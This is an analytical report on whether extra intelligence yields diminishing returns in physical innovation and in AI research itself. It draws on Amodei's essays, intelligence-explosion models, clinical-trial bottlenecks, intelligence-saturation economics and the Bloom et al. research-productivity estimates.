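# Diminishing returns to intelligence in physical innovation and in research on intelligence itself

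## The claim and the terms it needs

Diminishing returns to intelligence is the idea that each addition of thinking power to a field produces less new technology than the one before it. Invention also needs other inputs, such as experiments, materials, time and the consent of institutions. If these stay roughly constant while thinking power multiplies, they eventually limit how fast invention can go. The idea matters in forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI could add an enormous amount of thinking to science without adding any laboratories.

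Many writers accept some version of this claim for *physical innovation*, meaning new technology that requires work on physical things to discover or prove (drugs, materials, energy, machines). They disagree about *research on intelligence*, meaning research that produces more or better artificial thinking, through AI software or computer chips. If AI systems can do that research, it produces more of the intelligence it uses, and it is not obvious that diminishing returns still apply.

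In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea of diminishing returns to AI itself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. Amodei asks the same about intelligence and lists five factors that limit it, from the speed of cells to the laws of physics. In footnote 10, he discusses AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but expects its effect to be "smaller than you might imagine" because of decreasing marginal returns to intelligence. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what the extra intelligence can do.

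The opposing view is that research on intelligence is a separate case. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, start from a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. They think the output of AI research might well grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, even as that difficulty rises. They put the chance that progress would keep speeding up after full automation at about 50 per cent if only software improves, about 75 per cent if chip technology also improves, and about 90 per cent if machines also build the chips. These odds leave aside human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

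In a discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said Amodei's footnote assumes, without stating it, that AI will get only a bit smarter than the smartest human, perhaps two or three times as smart and certainly not a hundred, and that better algorithms won't make AI vastly cheaper to train. Amodei's text only partly supports this reading. He fixes a level of AI at the start of the essay, and his forecasts for the following 5 to 10 years concern AI at about that level. But in the footnote he describes AI getting smarter quickly, and he mentions no ceiling.

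Another commenter in the thread took Amodei to mean that even significantly smarter AI could not accomplish a great deal more. This reading fits the footnote better, and the commenter's objection to it is harder to answer. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get round the bottlenecks, when AI would devote many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has so far devoted to any topic.

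Amodei's claim is unclear partly because "effect" could mean the effect of AI-built AI on the pace of AI progress or on everything else. His closing remark, that the non-intelligence factors matter most for scientific progress outside AI, suggests he means the second. But he invokes a general rule and does not exempt AI research from it, so a reader can fairly take him to doubt both effects.

Amodei's 2026 writing bears mostly on the pace of AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he wrote that AI's ability to build better AI "may supercharge" economic growth, and described enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world. In September he wrote in stronger terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.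 He gave this as one of two reasons for the industry to slow down. The safety research organisation METR then assessed his company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and credited most of the speed-up to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

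By the end of November Amodei wanted a law against letting the process run free. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. He separates the use of AI as an aid to development from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor with no human taking part, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. For 60 to 90 days after training, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, a figure that the mathematician Olle Häggström found almost too small for words. (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants the race stopped altogether.)

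None of this formally retracts the footnote. In the September essay, Amodei still forecasts that AI will cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he gave a similar span, but counted it from the arrival of powerful AI. He now describes faster AI progress, while his forecast for medicine is about the same, as one would expect if he meant the footnote to describe the world outside AI. If he meant it to describe AI progress itself, it is hard to reconcile with "drastically faster", unless readers in 2024 were imagining a very great deal of progress.

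Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that some people apply the phrase *recursive self-improvement* to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology, while others reserve it for full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for instance, the full version means systems that can build their own successors entirely. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this, because progress could still slow down if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. In this report, a *software intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration driven by better AI software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

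### What "returns to intelligence" can mean

Amodei illustrates marginal returns with an air force, which needs planes and pilots. Suppose it has a hundred single-seat planes. The fiftieth pilot puts one more plane in the air, but the hundred-and-first is useful only when another pilot is ill. The *marginal return* to pilots, meaning what one more pilot adds with everything else fixed, has dropped almost to nothing when the *total return*, the number of planes flying, is at its highest. People easily confuse the two. Evidence that the last addition of intelligence achieved little does not show that all the additions together achieved little.

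Economists usually measure how an output responds to an input by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in that input, with the other inputs fixed. If output is the input raised to the power *a*, the elasticity is *a* at every scale. When *a* = 0.5, doubling the input raises output by about 41 per cent, a hundredfold increase raises it tenfold, and a millionfold increase raises it a thousandfold. Marginal returns keep falling, but output has no ceiling. With pilots and a fixed number of planes, output reaches a ceiling once every plane has a pilot, and the elasticity falls to zero. Both cases count as diminishing returns, but they imply very different futures for a world with abundant, cheap intelligence.

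Which of them applies depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When σ is below one, the scarcer input limits the result however plentiful the other becomes. Amodei adds that some constraints that are hard in the short run soften later, because intelligence can be used to remove them, for example by finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

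"Diminishing returns" has a further, more serious ambiguity. Amodei uses it to mean that, at a given moment, adding more thinking to the same laboratories helps less and less because the laboratories become the limit. Economists who study growth generally mean that ideas get harder to find as a technology advances, even if researchers, equipment and budgets all grow together. A field could suffer badly from either without suffering much from the other, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find in some industry is little help in predicting whether a shortage of equipment would hold back a million new researchers, and vice versa.

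### Copies, speed and quality

Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general problem-solving ability that works across many domains and includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He concedes that researchers dispute whether a single such ability exists. Intelligence can increase in quality or in quantity (more copies or higher speed), and his definition of *powerful AI* includes both. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By simple multiplication, a million copies would do as much thinking in a year as 10 to 100 million people.

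One should not simply multiply the number of copies by their speed, because a hundred copies cannot shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the previous one, whereas a single system running a hundred times faster can. Copies also duplicate work by trying the same ideas. A faster system must still wait for the physical world or slow software to respond, a limit Amodei includes in the definition.

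Quality is harder to handle because nobody has a unit for it. The LessWrong commenter contrasts AI two or three times smarter than people with AI a hundred times smarter, but no scale exists for checking either number. Cunningham and colleagues say AI capabilities are notoriously difficult to measure, and they use two imperfect measures: an index from the research group Epoch AI, and METR's estimates of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete.

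Economic models usually work around this by converting quality into quantity, asking how many ordinary researchers would produce the same progress as one better researcher. This works only if such a number exists. Amodei observes that a tiny number of people, often the same ones repeatedly, make the major discoveries in biology, which is a reason to doubt that it does. If no number of average scientists would have made those discoveries, a model that only counts researchers leaves out something important. It could also understate what smarter AI would do, which is roughly the commenter's worry in another form.

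### The standard model of research

The model that most of this debate relies on descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues begin from it too. In words: the amount by which a technology improves this year depends on how much research goes into it now and on how far it has already come. As a formula:

growth of A = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, and "growth of A" is the amount added to it per unit of time. For AI software, *A* is *algorithmic efficiency*, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold, or a little over nine doublings. *R* is *research effort*, which includes all the researchers, AI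 systems and equipment used to find new ideas. The constant δ only sets the scale.

The *duplication exponent*, λ, describes how much effort is wasted when teams work in parallel. If λ is one, doubling the effort at a given moment doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because the additional teams partly repeat others' work.

The *diminishing-returns exponent*, β, captures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

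growth of A / A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

When β is above zero, a technology improves more slowly in percentage terms as it gets better, unless effort rises to compensate. Each doubling of the technology multiplies the effort needed for steady growth by 2^(β/λ), which is 2^β when there is no duplication (λ = 1) and larger when there is. If β is between zero and one, past discoveries still help later researchers, but less than in proportion.

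The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort grows at a steady percentage rate, the technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate, so r is the ratio of the two exponents, λ/β. The values below are illustrations, not estimates for any industry.

| λ | β | r | Effort needed for steady growth after one doubling of the technology |
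|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 8 times as much |

The formula makes two questionable simplifications. It treats λ and β as constant, which Cunningham and colleagues decline to assume, and it treats *R* as a single quantity. Multiplying the researchers in a field by a thousand without adding equipment would raise *R* by less than a thousandfold, and perhaps hardly at all. This is where Amodei's bottlenecks enter the formula, and we can't tell how severe they are from a value of r estimated over decades in which researchers and equipment grew together. Davidson and colleagues make the same caution about chips, noting that historical returns come from doubling every input to hardware research and that doubling only the thinking would yield less.

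### Software, chip technology and chip production

"AI progress" is itself a bundle. Davidson and colleagues divide it into three parts, each with a feedback loop of its own.

*Software* covers training algorithms, improvements made after training, synthetic data, ways of using more computation while a model runs, and anything else that makes AI better without more or better chips. *Chip technology* is the quality of the chips. It covers research and design work at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. *Chip production* is the quantity of chips. It includes mining raw materials and building and running factories.

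More and better chips improve AI even if the software stays the same. They allow larger training runs, which produce better models, and they allow more copies of a model to run at once, which has much the same effect on automated research as hiring more researchers.

The delays vary considerably. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after training can arrive much sooner. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips change little. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about twelve months, based on the growth of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue as a proxy for growth in the total number of chips. Building new factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the work in the same order, with software first, then chip design, then chip production. Software work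 is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves. Data on chip engineering is harder to get because engineers tend to pass on their skills from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, and AI has progressed slowly in robotics.

By the definitions used here, chip technology belongs to both physical innovation and research on intelligence. Davidson and colleagues class it as virtual because they count only the thinking, but they also note that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. A factory can produce more chips of an existing design without discovering anything, so β has no direct bearing on chip production. If robots can build robots and everything else a factory requires, twice as many robots can build twice as much, until raw materials run short.

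### Three claims inside one exception

Somebody who calls AI research an exception to diminishing returns may be making any of three claims, and often makes them all at once.

One claim is that diminishing returns are milder in computing than in medicine or agriculture, meaning that β is lower or r is higher in the formula. This is a comparison between industries and would make sense even if no AI system ever did research.

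Another is that the results feed back into the research. Better AI is a better researcher, or a cheaper one that can run in more copies, so *R* rises when *A* does. This concerns what the product is used for and involves no assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The last is that physical inputs matter less. Testing a new training method means running a computation, without culturing cells or recruiting patients. The claim concerns what *R* consists of and how far extra thinking can raise it when everything else is held fixed.

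Any of these can be true alone. Suppose that each halving of the cost of solar panels took only slightly more research than the one before. Returns would diminish slowly, but the panels would not help design better ones, and the work would still need furnaces and test sites. Pure mathematics is close to the opposite case, since it needs very little equipment, but its problems may get harder as quickly as those in any other field. A new theorem also does not usually increase the number of mathematicians.

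People most easily overlook the case of feedback without the other two. For example, a machine might do all the research on its own successor, so that doubling its ability doubles the research effort, in a field where λ is 1 and β is 3. After each doubling, keeping growth steady takes eight times the effort, but the machine supplies only twice as much, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was. Progress dwindles even though the feedback loop is real and involves no human, and it dwindles faster if the machine also has to wait for laboratory results.

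By the same arithmetic, if effort rises in proportion to *A*, percentage growth varies as *A* to the power λ − β, so the loop accelerates only when λ is larger than β, meaning r exceeds one. This threshold does not depend on how computing compares with other industries. Returns could diminish much more slowly in AI research than in medicine and still leave r below one. If r were high in every industry, AI research could meet the threshold with ordinary returns, and the other industries would not accelerate because they lack the loop. Acceleration does not strictly require physical inputs to be unimportant, since they might grow as well. Davidson and colleagues give their highest odds to the case in which machines also build the chips, which is the most physical of the three cases.

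In his footnote, Amodei expects the feedback to happen, but he offers no view on how steeply ideas in AI get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues base their odds on that evidence. His argument relies instead on factors that do not grow with intelligence. It is unclear whether these include factors inside an AI company, such as the computation available for experiments, or only those in hospitals, laboratories and governments.

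## Why extra intelligence buys less and less in physical innovation

Amodei offers his five limiting factors as a guess, and he meant them to apply to all of science and society. Some stop a clever researcher completely, while others only cause delay.

### Five factors that do not grow with intelligence

The first limit on the list is the speed of the outside world. A biologist may wait days or weeks for bacteria to grow. Animal experiments can take months and human ones years. Amodei adds that many experiments must be done in sequence, because each depends on the result of the last. A project that needs five three-month animal experiments in a row will take at least fifteen months, however many people are thinking about it. Better thinking can save time only by making some of those experiments unnecessary.

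Amodei uses particle physics as his example of the need for data. Physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, the problem is more the quality of the data than the quantity. Amodei once collected large sets of protein measurements that did not record which types of cell the proteins came from or where in the cell they had been, so no amount of analysis could recover that information from them.

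Intrinsic complexity limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about ten days, and each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement. Some problems look hopelessly complicated but aren't chaotic, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Decades of careful physics modelling made slow progress on that problem before the AI system AlphaFold did much better.

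As examples of constraints from humans, Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which all work but which regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, recounts that around 1965, after many years of steady gains in speed, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 took second place. Airliners today still fly slower than sound, in large part because of fuel costs and noise, so misplaced fear is only part of the explanation. A shortage of clever engineers was not a cause. Amodei expects a well-behaved AI to respect laws and people's wishes even where they are inefficient.

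Physical laws are the only factor he treats as absolute. His examples include the speed of light and two limits on computers. Transistors become unreliable when engineers pack them too tightly, and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum of energy, about three billionths of a trillionth of a joule at room temperature. Present chips use far more than this, so they still have a lot of room to become more efficient.

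### A drug on its way through clinical trials

Clinical trials involve most of these factors at once. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials more abundant, uses osteoporosis as her main example. The disease weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause, and a new drug for it goes through roughly the following steps.

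In drug development, thinking helps most at the start, when chemists look for a molecule. Santoro (2026) accepts that AI has transformed this search, but argues that the search was never the expensive part of making a medicine, or the part where most drugs fail.

Animal tests take months. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal test, because rats without ovaries lose bone and respond to drugs much as women do after the menopause. Phase III trials, the large final tests of whether a drug works, succeed 83.7 per cent of the time in osteoporosis, compared with an average of about 57.8 per cent across diseases.

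An American developer typically needs approval from an ethics board and must also apply to the federal regulator, the FDA, before giving a drug to people. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. AI can speed up drafting the FDA application, but only the authorities can drop the FDA review.

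Then the developer needs participants. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that recruiting them takes years, and that academic researchers wait 12 to 18 months for a grant. Software can help with recruitment by choosing better sites and matching patients to trials. Perrigo (2026) reports in *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* that the company Formation Bio already uses AI to speed up trials.

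The Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones before they can compare the new drug with existing treatment. Analysing the results faster doesn't shorten this wait.

Amodei makes a better argument in his 2024 essay than in his remark to Patel. Trials are slow, he writes, largely because most drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to prove it. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. But the vaccines were also easier to test quickly, because infections were common in the pandemic and people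 fell ill within days of catching the virus. A trial of a drug that prevented every fracture would still have to wait for people in the comparison group to have theirs. Developers could shorten the wait by enrolling more people, but that would add to the cost, which already deters them.

A *surrogate endpoint*, a biological marker that predicts the outcome patients care about but changes sooner, could save more time. Bone density, for example, predicts fractures. AI could help find such markers, but the effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo blames data scattered among companies, weak funding for work that benefits every competitor, and a long and opaque regulatory process, rather than a lack of scientific capability. More intelligence might help people argue for reform, but it can't guarantee agreement.

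Teslo is right that a better drug doesn't automatically have a faster trial, but AI could still produce more medicines by raising the success rate. About 10 per cent of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised this to 50 per cent, the same number of candidates would yield five times as many medicines, even if every trial took as long as before. Osteoporosis is a reason not to count on this. Its good animal model and high success rate ought to attract developers, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development because proving that one works costs so much. Teslo also cites a 2015 estimate that bringing a cancer drug to market one year sooner raises investment in research by 7 to 23 per cent. If trials stay slow, fewer people may try to use the better drug designs.

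Clinical trial timelines have grown by more than a third over the past decade, according to Bain's brief *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI*. Specialists who met at the Duke Clinical Research Institute concluded that barriers to implementation, rather than technical limits, are now the main obstacle to using AI in late-stage trials (*AI in Clinical Development Think Tank Meeting Brief*, 2026).

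### Complementary inputs

Thinking and experiments work together rather like the pilots and planes in Amodei's air force, except that the limit comes on gradually. Economists call such inputs complements. A simple formula gives the idea:

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/K)

*Y* is the pace of invention, *I* is intelligence, and *K* is the physical input, such as laboratories, machines and trial participants. The formula is easiest to understand as a sum of times. Suppose an invention takes six months of thinking and six months of experiments, and the two cannot overlap. If the thinking goes twice as fast, it takes three months, but the experiments still take six. The invention now takes nine months instead of twelve, so the pace rises by a third. The table keeps *K* at 1.

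| Intelligence (I) | Months of thinking | Months in total | Pace of invention (Y) | Gain in Y from 1% more intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 6.06 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

*Y* never exceeds 2, however large *I* becomes, because the experiments still take six months. Raising *I* from 1 to 2 increases *Y* about twice as much as raising *I* from 10 to 100. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program helps less and less as the other parts come to take nearly all the running time.

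The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5 in this formula. The ceiling of 2 comes from assuming that experiments initially take half the time. If they took a tenth of it, the ceiling would be 10. The argument from complements therefore shows that there is a limit for a given *K*, but how close that limit is depends on how much of the work is physical.

### The intelligence-saturation model

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a Brookings Institution working paper by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu, applies the same reasoning to production in a whole economy. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording explains the idea with baseball. A player with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because his arm moves only so fast.

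Their model has two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people could do remotely, and the physical sector covers everything that needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thinking they require. Workers can move between the sectors, but AI replaces them only in the intelligence sector. The economy then combines what the two sectors produce:

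Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

*P* is the output of the physical sector, *I* the output of the intelligence sector, and τ the weight on the physical side. The exponent ρ is another way of writing σ. Setting ρ to −1 and τ to 0.5 gives the formula of the previous example, with *P* in place of *K*. When ρ is below zero, meaning σ is below one, and *P* stays fixed while *I* grows indefinitely, *Y* approaches a limit of τ^(1/ρ) times *P*. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It occurs at their baseline σ of 0.6, but when they raise σ to 1.33, more AI keeps adding to output.

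The result depends on σ, which nobody has measured for intelligence and physical work, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They borrow the figure of 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing, because they see capital as more like a physical input and labour as more like intelligence. I find the analogy loose, since much factory labour is physical.

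The ceiling also depends on τ, which Kording and Marinescu set at 0.2 to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall, rather than estimating it from data. With σ at 0.6, τ at 0.2 and both inputs starting at 1, the ceiling is about 11 instead of 2, so an economy could change enormously before it saturates.

They keep *P* nearly fixed because it grows much more slowly than AI. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate it doubles in about 21 years, whereas the price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months.

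A more serious problem is that the model describes making things, not inventing them. Its general form includes a term for the productivity of the physical sector, which a better machine tool would raise, but Kording and Marinescu hold that term at 1 in all their simulations. The model therefore shows that the gains from intelligence level off for a given physical technology, which is hard to dispute, but it gives little indication of how far intelligence could improve the technology.

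### The evidence for saturation

The first evidence Kording and Marinescu give for the model concerns individual people. They report that, among the top 3 per cent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. They also cite the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed children with IQs above 140 and found that they did reasonably well in life but were not all great successes. Two future Nobel laureates were tested for his study and rejected because their scores were too low.

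None of this evidence measures how much extra intelligence helps invention. Earnings also depend on occupation, luck and ambition, so a brilliant mathematician may earn less than a moderately clever banker. The two rejected laureates suggest that the test missed something important about scientific ability, but that doesn't show that ability has diminishing returns. Above all, the studies cover only the human range. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against Intelligence* argued that even if intelligence matters little among humans, it could still matter for a superintelligence far outside that range. The studies also compare individual people, so they have no bearing on what a million fast copies could do.

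For science as a whole, Kording and Marinescu point to falling research productivity in many industries. This is mostly evidence that ideas get harder to find, not that laboratories are scarce. They note one exception, which is that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s. They suggest that intelligence may do better when applied to innovation in intelligence than to physical innovation.

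Earlier computing is a closer comparison. Computers became cheaper very quickly, yet even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth. This is good evidence that a vast increase in one input can have a modest effect. It is less clear which other input was scarce, though it may well have been human intelligence, since computers of that period could calculate but could not do most of the thinking in an office or laboratory.

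In the last group of studies, on generative AI, some experiments on particular tasks found productivity gains of 15 to 56 per cent, but Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time, which averages to 1.4 per cent across all workers. Kording and Marinescu regard these small effects as consistent with saturation, but they are equally consistent with people having only begun to use systems that were much weaker than those of 2026.

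### How intelligence could get round the bottlenecks

Amodei himself expects intelligence to loosen most of these limits eventually. In the example, researchers can loosen them by raising *K*, by moving work from *K* to *I*, or by making it easier to substitute one for the other.

Better instruments raise *K*. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades, so a laboratory with the same budget can learn far more. Choosing better experiments has the same effect. If one well-designed experiment settles a question that used to take two, the same laboratories can answer twice as many questions, as though *K* had doubled.

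Simulation moves work from *K* to *I*. If computers took over nine-tenths of the experiments, 11.4 of the original twelve months would speed up with intelligence, and the other 0.6, the remaining laboratory work, would not. σ could also rise as researchers find more ways to replace equipment with thought. The table compares these cases, with the pace set to 1 when *I* and *K* are both 1.

| What changes | Pace (Y) when I = 100 | Ceiling on Y |
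|---|---|---|
| Nothing (K = 1, σ = 0.5) | 1.98 | 2 |
| K rises to 2 | 3.92 | 4 |
| K rises to 10 | 18.2 | 20 |
| Simulation replaces nine-tenths of experiments | 16.8 | 20 |
| σ rises to 1, K = 1 | 10 | None |
| σ rises to 1.33, K = 1 | 18.8 | None |

Raising *K* only raises the ceiling, though raising it tenfold would transform medicine. Removing the ceiling requires σ of one or more, which means that intelligence must keep substituting for physical work however little of that work is left. This assumes much more than that simulation will replace many experiments.

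Amodei's forecast for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, is a tenfold acceleration. In the example with σ at 0.5, no amount of intelligence achieves this unless *K* rises above 5. He thinks it could because, by his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and these discoveries are often tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. He also believes that many of them were delayed because nobody had thought of them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Such connections are easier to see afterwards, though, and we can't infer from one case how many others remain to be found.

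Parallel experiments raise *K* in a more limited way, because they produce more results a year without making any single result arrive sooner. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the second rate is no faster. He doubts the second because some experiments have to follow others, and a single year leaves time for very few rounds.

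Teslo's strongest objection applies to simulation. AI systems for drug development learn mainly from animals and from cells in dishes, which represent human biology imperfectly. To predict reliably what a drug will do in people, they need much more human data, which comes from trials. If she is right, simulations can't replace trials until more trials have been run. Small early trials finish fairly quickly, so this delays simulations from replacing trials but doesn't rule it out, and it makes faster permission for early trials more valuable than it looks.

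A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be limited mainly by intelligence rather than hardware. In that case better AI would also expand the physical sector, and *P* would not stay nearly fixed. Kording and Marinescu allow for robots that replace people at scale, and propose redrawing the sectors so that one contains whatever machines can do and the other contains whatever still needs people. This preserves the mathematics, but the bottleneck is then work that needs people rather than physical work as such.

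A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that the bottlenecks are permanent, and may well be right. The argument for diminishing returns still holds if they are temporary, because ways around them take years to build and test, while intelligence multiplies in months.

### Why the world has changed little so far

The economist Noah Smith took up this question in a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, and Smith thinks people have clearly built machines smarter than themselves. Yet most people live much as before, employment has not changed dramatically, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing.

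Smith contrasts Teslo's explanation, which is bottlenecks, with that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence itself has an upper limit. Chollet describes intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into results, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. On this view, a much smarter scientist would not be much more useful even with unlimited laboratories, because the available data contain only so much information and good human scientists already extract most of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

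Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds, but gives three reasons to expect large gains anyway. First, people can manufacture more AI and robots for it to control, but not more people. Second, AI could pick up skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors for chip-making machines using small tricks spread among many employees, and AI might learn these tricks through sensors and cameras in the factory and improve on them. Third, AI might find regularities in nature too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Human language appears to have such regularities, and Smith wonders whether plasma or turbulence does too.

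These are ways of getting more from *I* and *K* without a smarter individual mind, and Smith admits they are speculative. A commenter on Noahpinion pointed out that capital has diminishing returns too, and that AI hardware wears out and faces severe bottlenecks. Smith agreed that there is an equilibrium. He said he expects each worker to end up with far more machinery, as happened in the industrial revolution, but doesn't expect output to grow to infinity.

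The best objection, from another reader, is to the puzzle itself. Good models had existed for only about a year, the reader wrote, and designing products, building production lines and scaling them up takes time. If so, we should expect a largely unchanged world in 2026 whether the returns to intelligence are high or low. On this view, the physical world is slow, but its slowness doesn't show how much will eventually change. As with the osteoporosis trials, a drug that entered a three-year trial in the autumn of 2025 will not have a result before the autumn of 2028, however good the AI that designed it.

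## Whether computing is an exception among industries

Laboratories are scarce, and ideas also get harder to find. The first claim made for research on intelligence is that ideas become harder to find more slowly in computing than in other industries. Most of the evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their 2017 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of research in several industries with the resulting progress. A revised version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

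### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicines

Bloom and colleagues define *research productivity* as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same 2 per cent, research productivity has halved.

Rather than counting staff, they calculate the number of researchers by dividing an industry's research spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, so it includes spending on equipment, converted into researchers. It also partly adjusts for talent, because if a field expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, the calculated number of researchers will rise less than the number of staff.

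For chips, the measure of technology is the number of transistors on a computer's main processor. This number has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is continuous growth of about 35 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment worldwide. Research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of the transistor count hardly changed. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

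The same method gives the following results elsewhere. For the whole American economy, technology is measured by *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The ranges for crops span the results from two measures of research, a narrow one that covers only better seeds and a wider one that also includes protection from pests and weeds.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
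|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | Fell 12- to 52-fold | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | Fell 6- to 19-fold | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | Fell 4- to 12-fold | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7- to 11-fold | From a 1.7-fold rise to a 4-fold fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |
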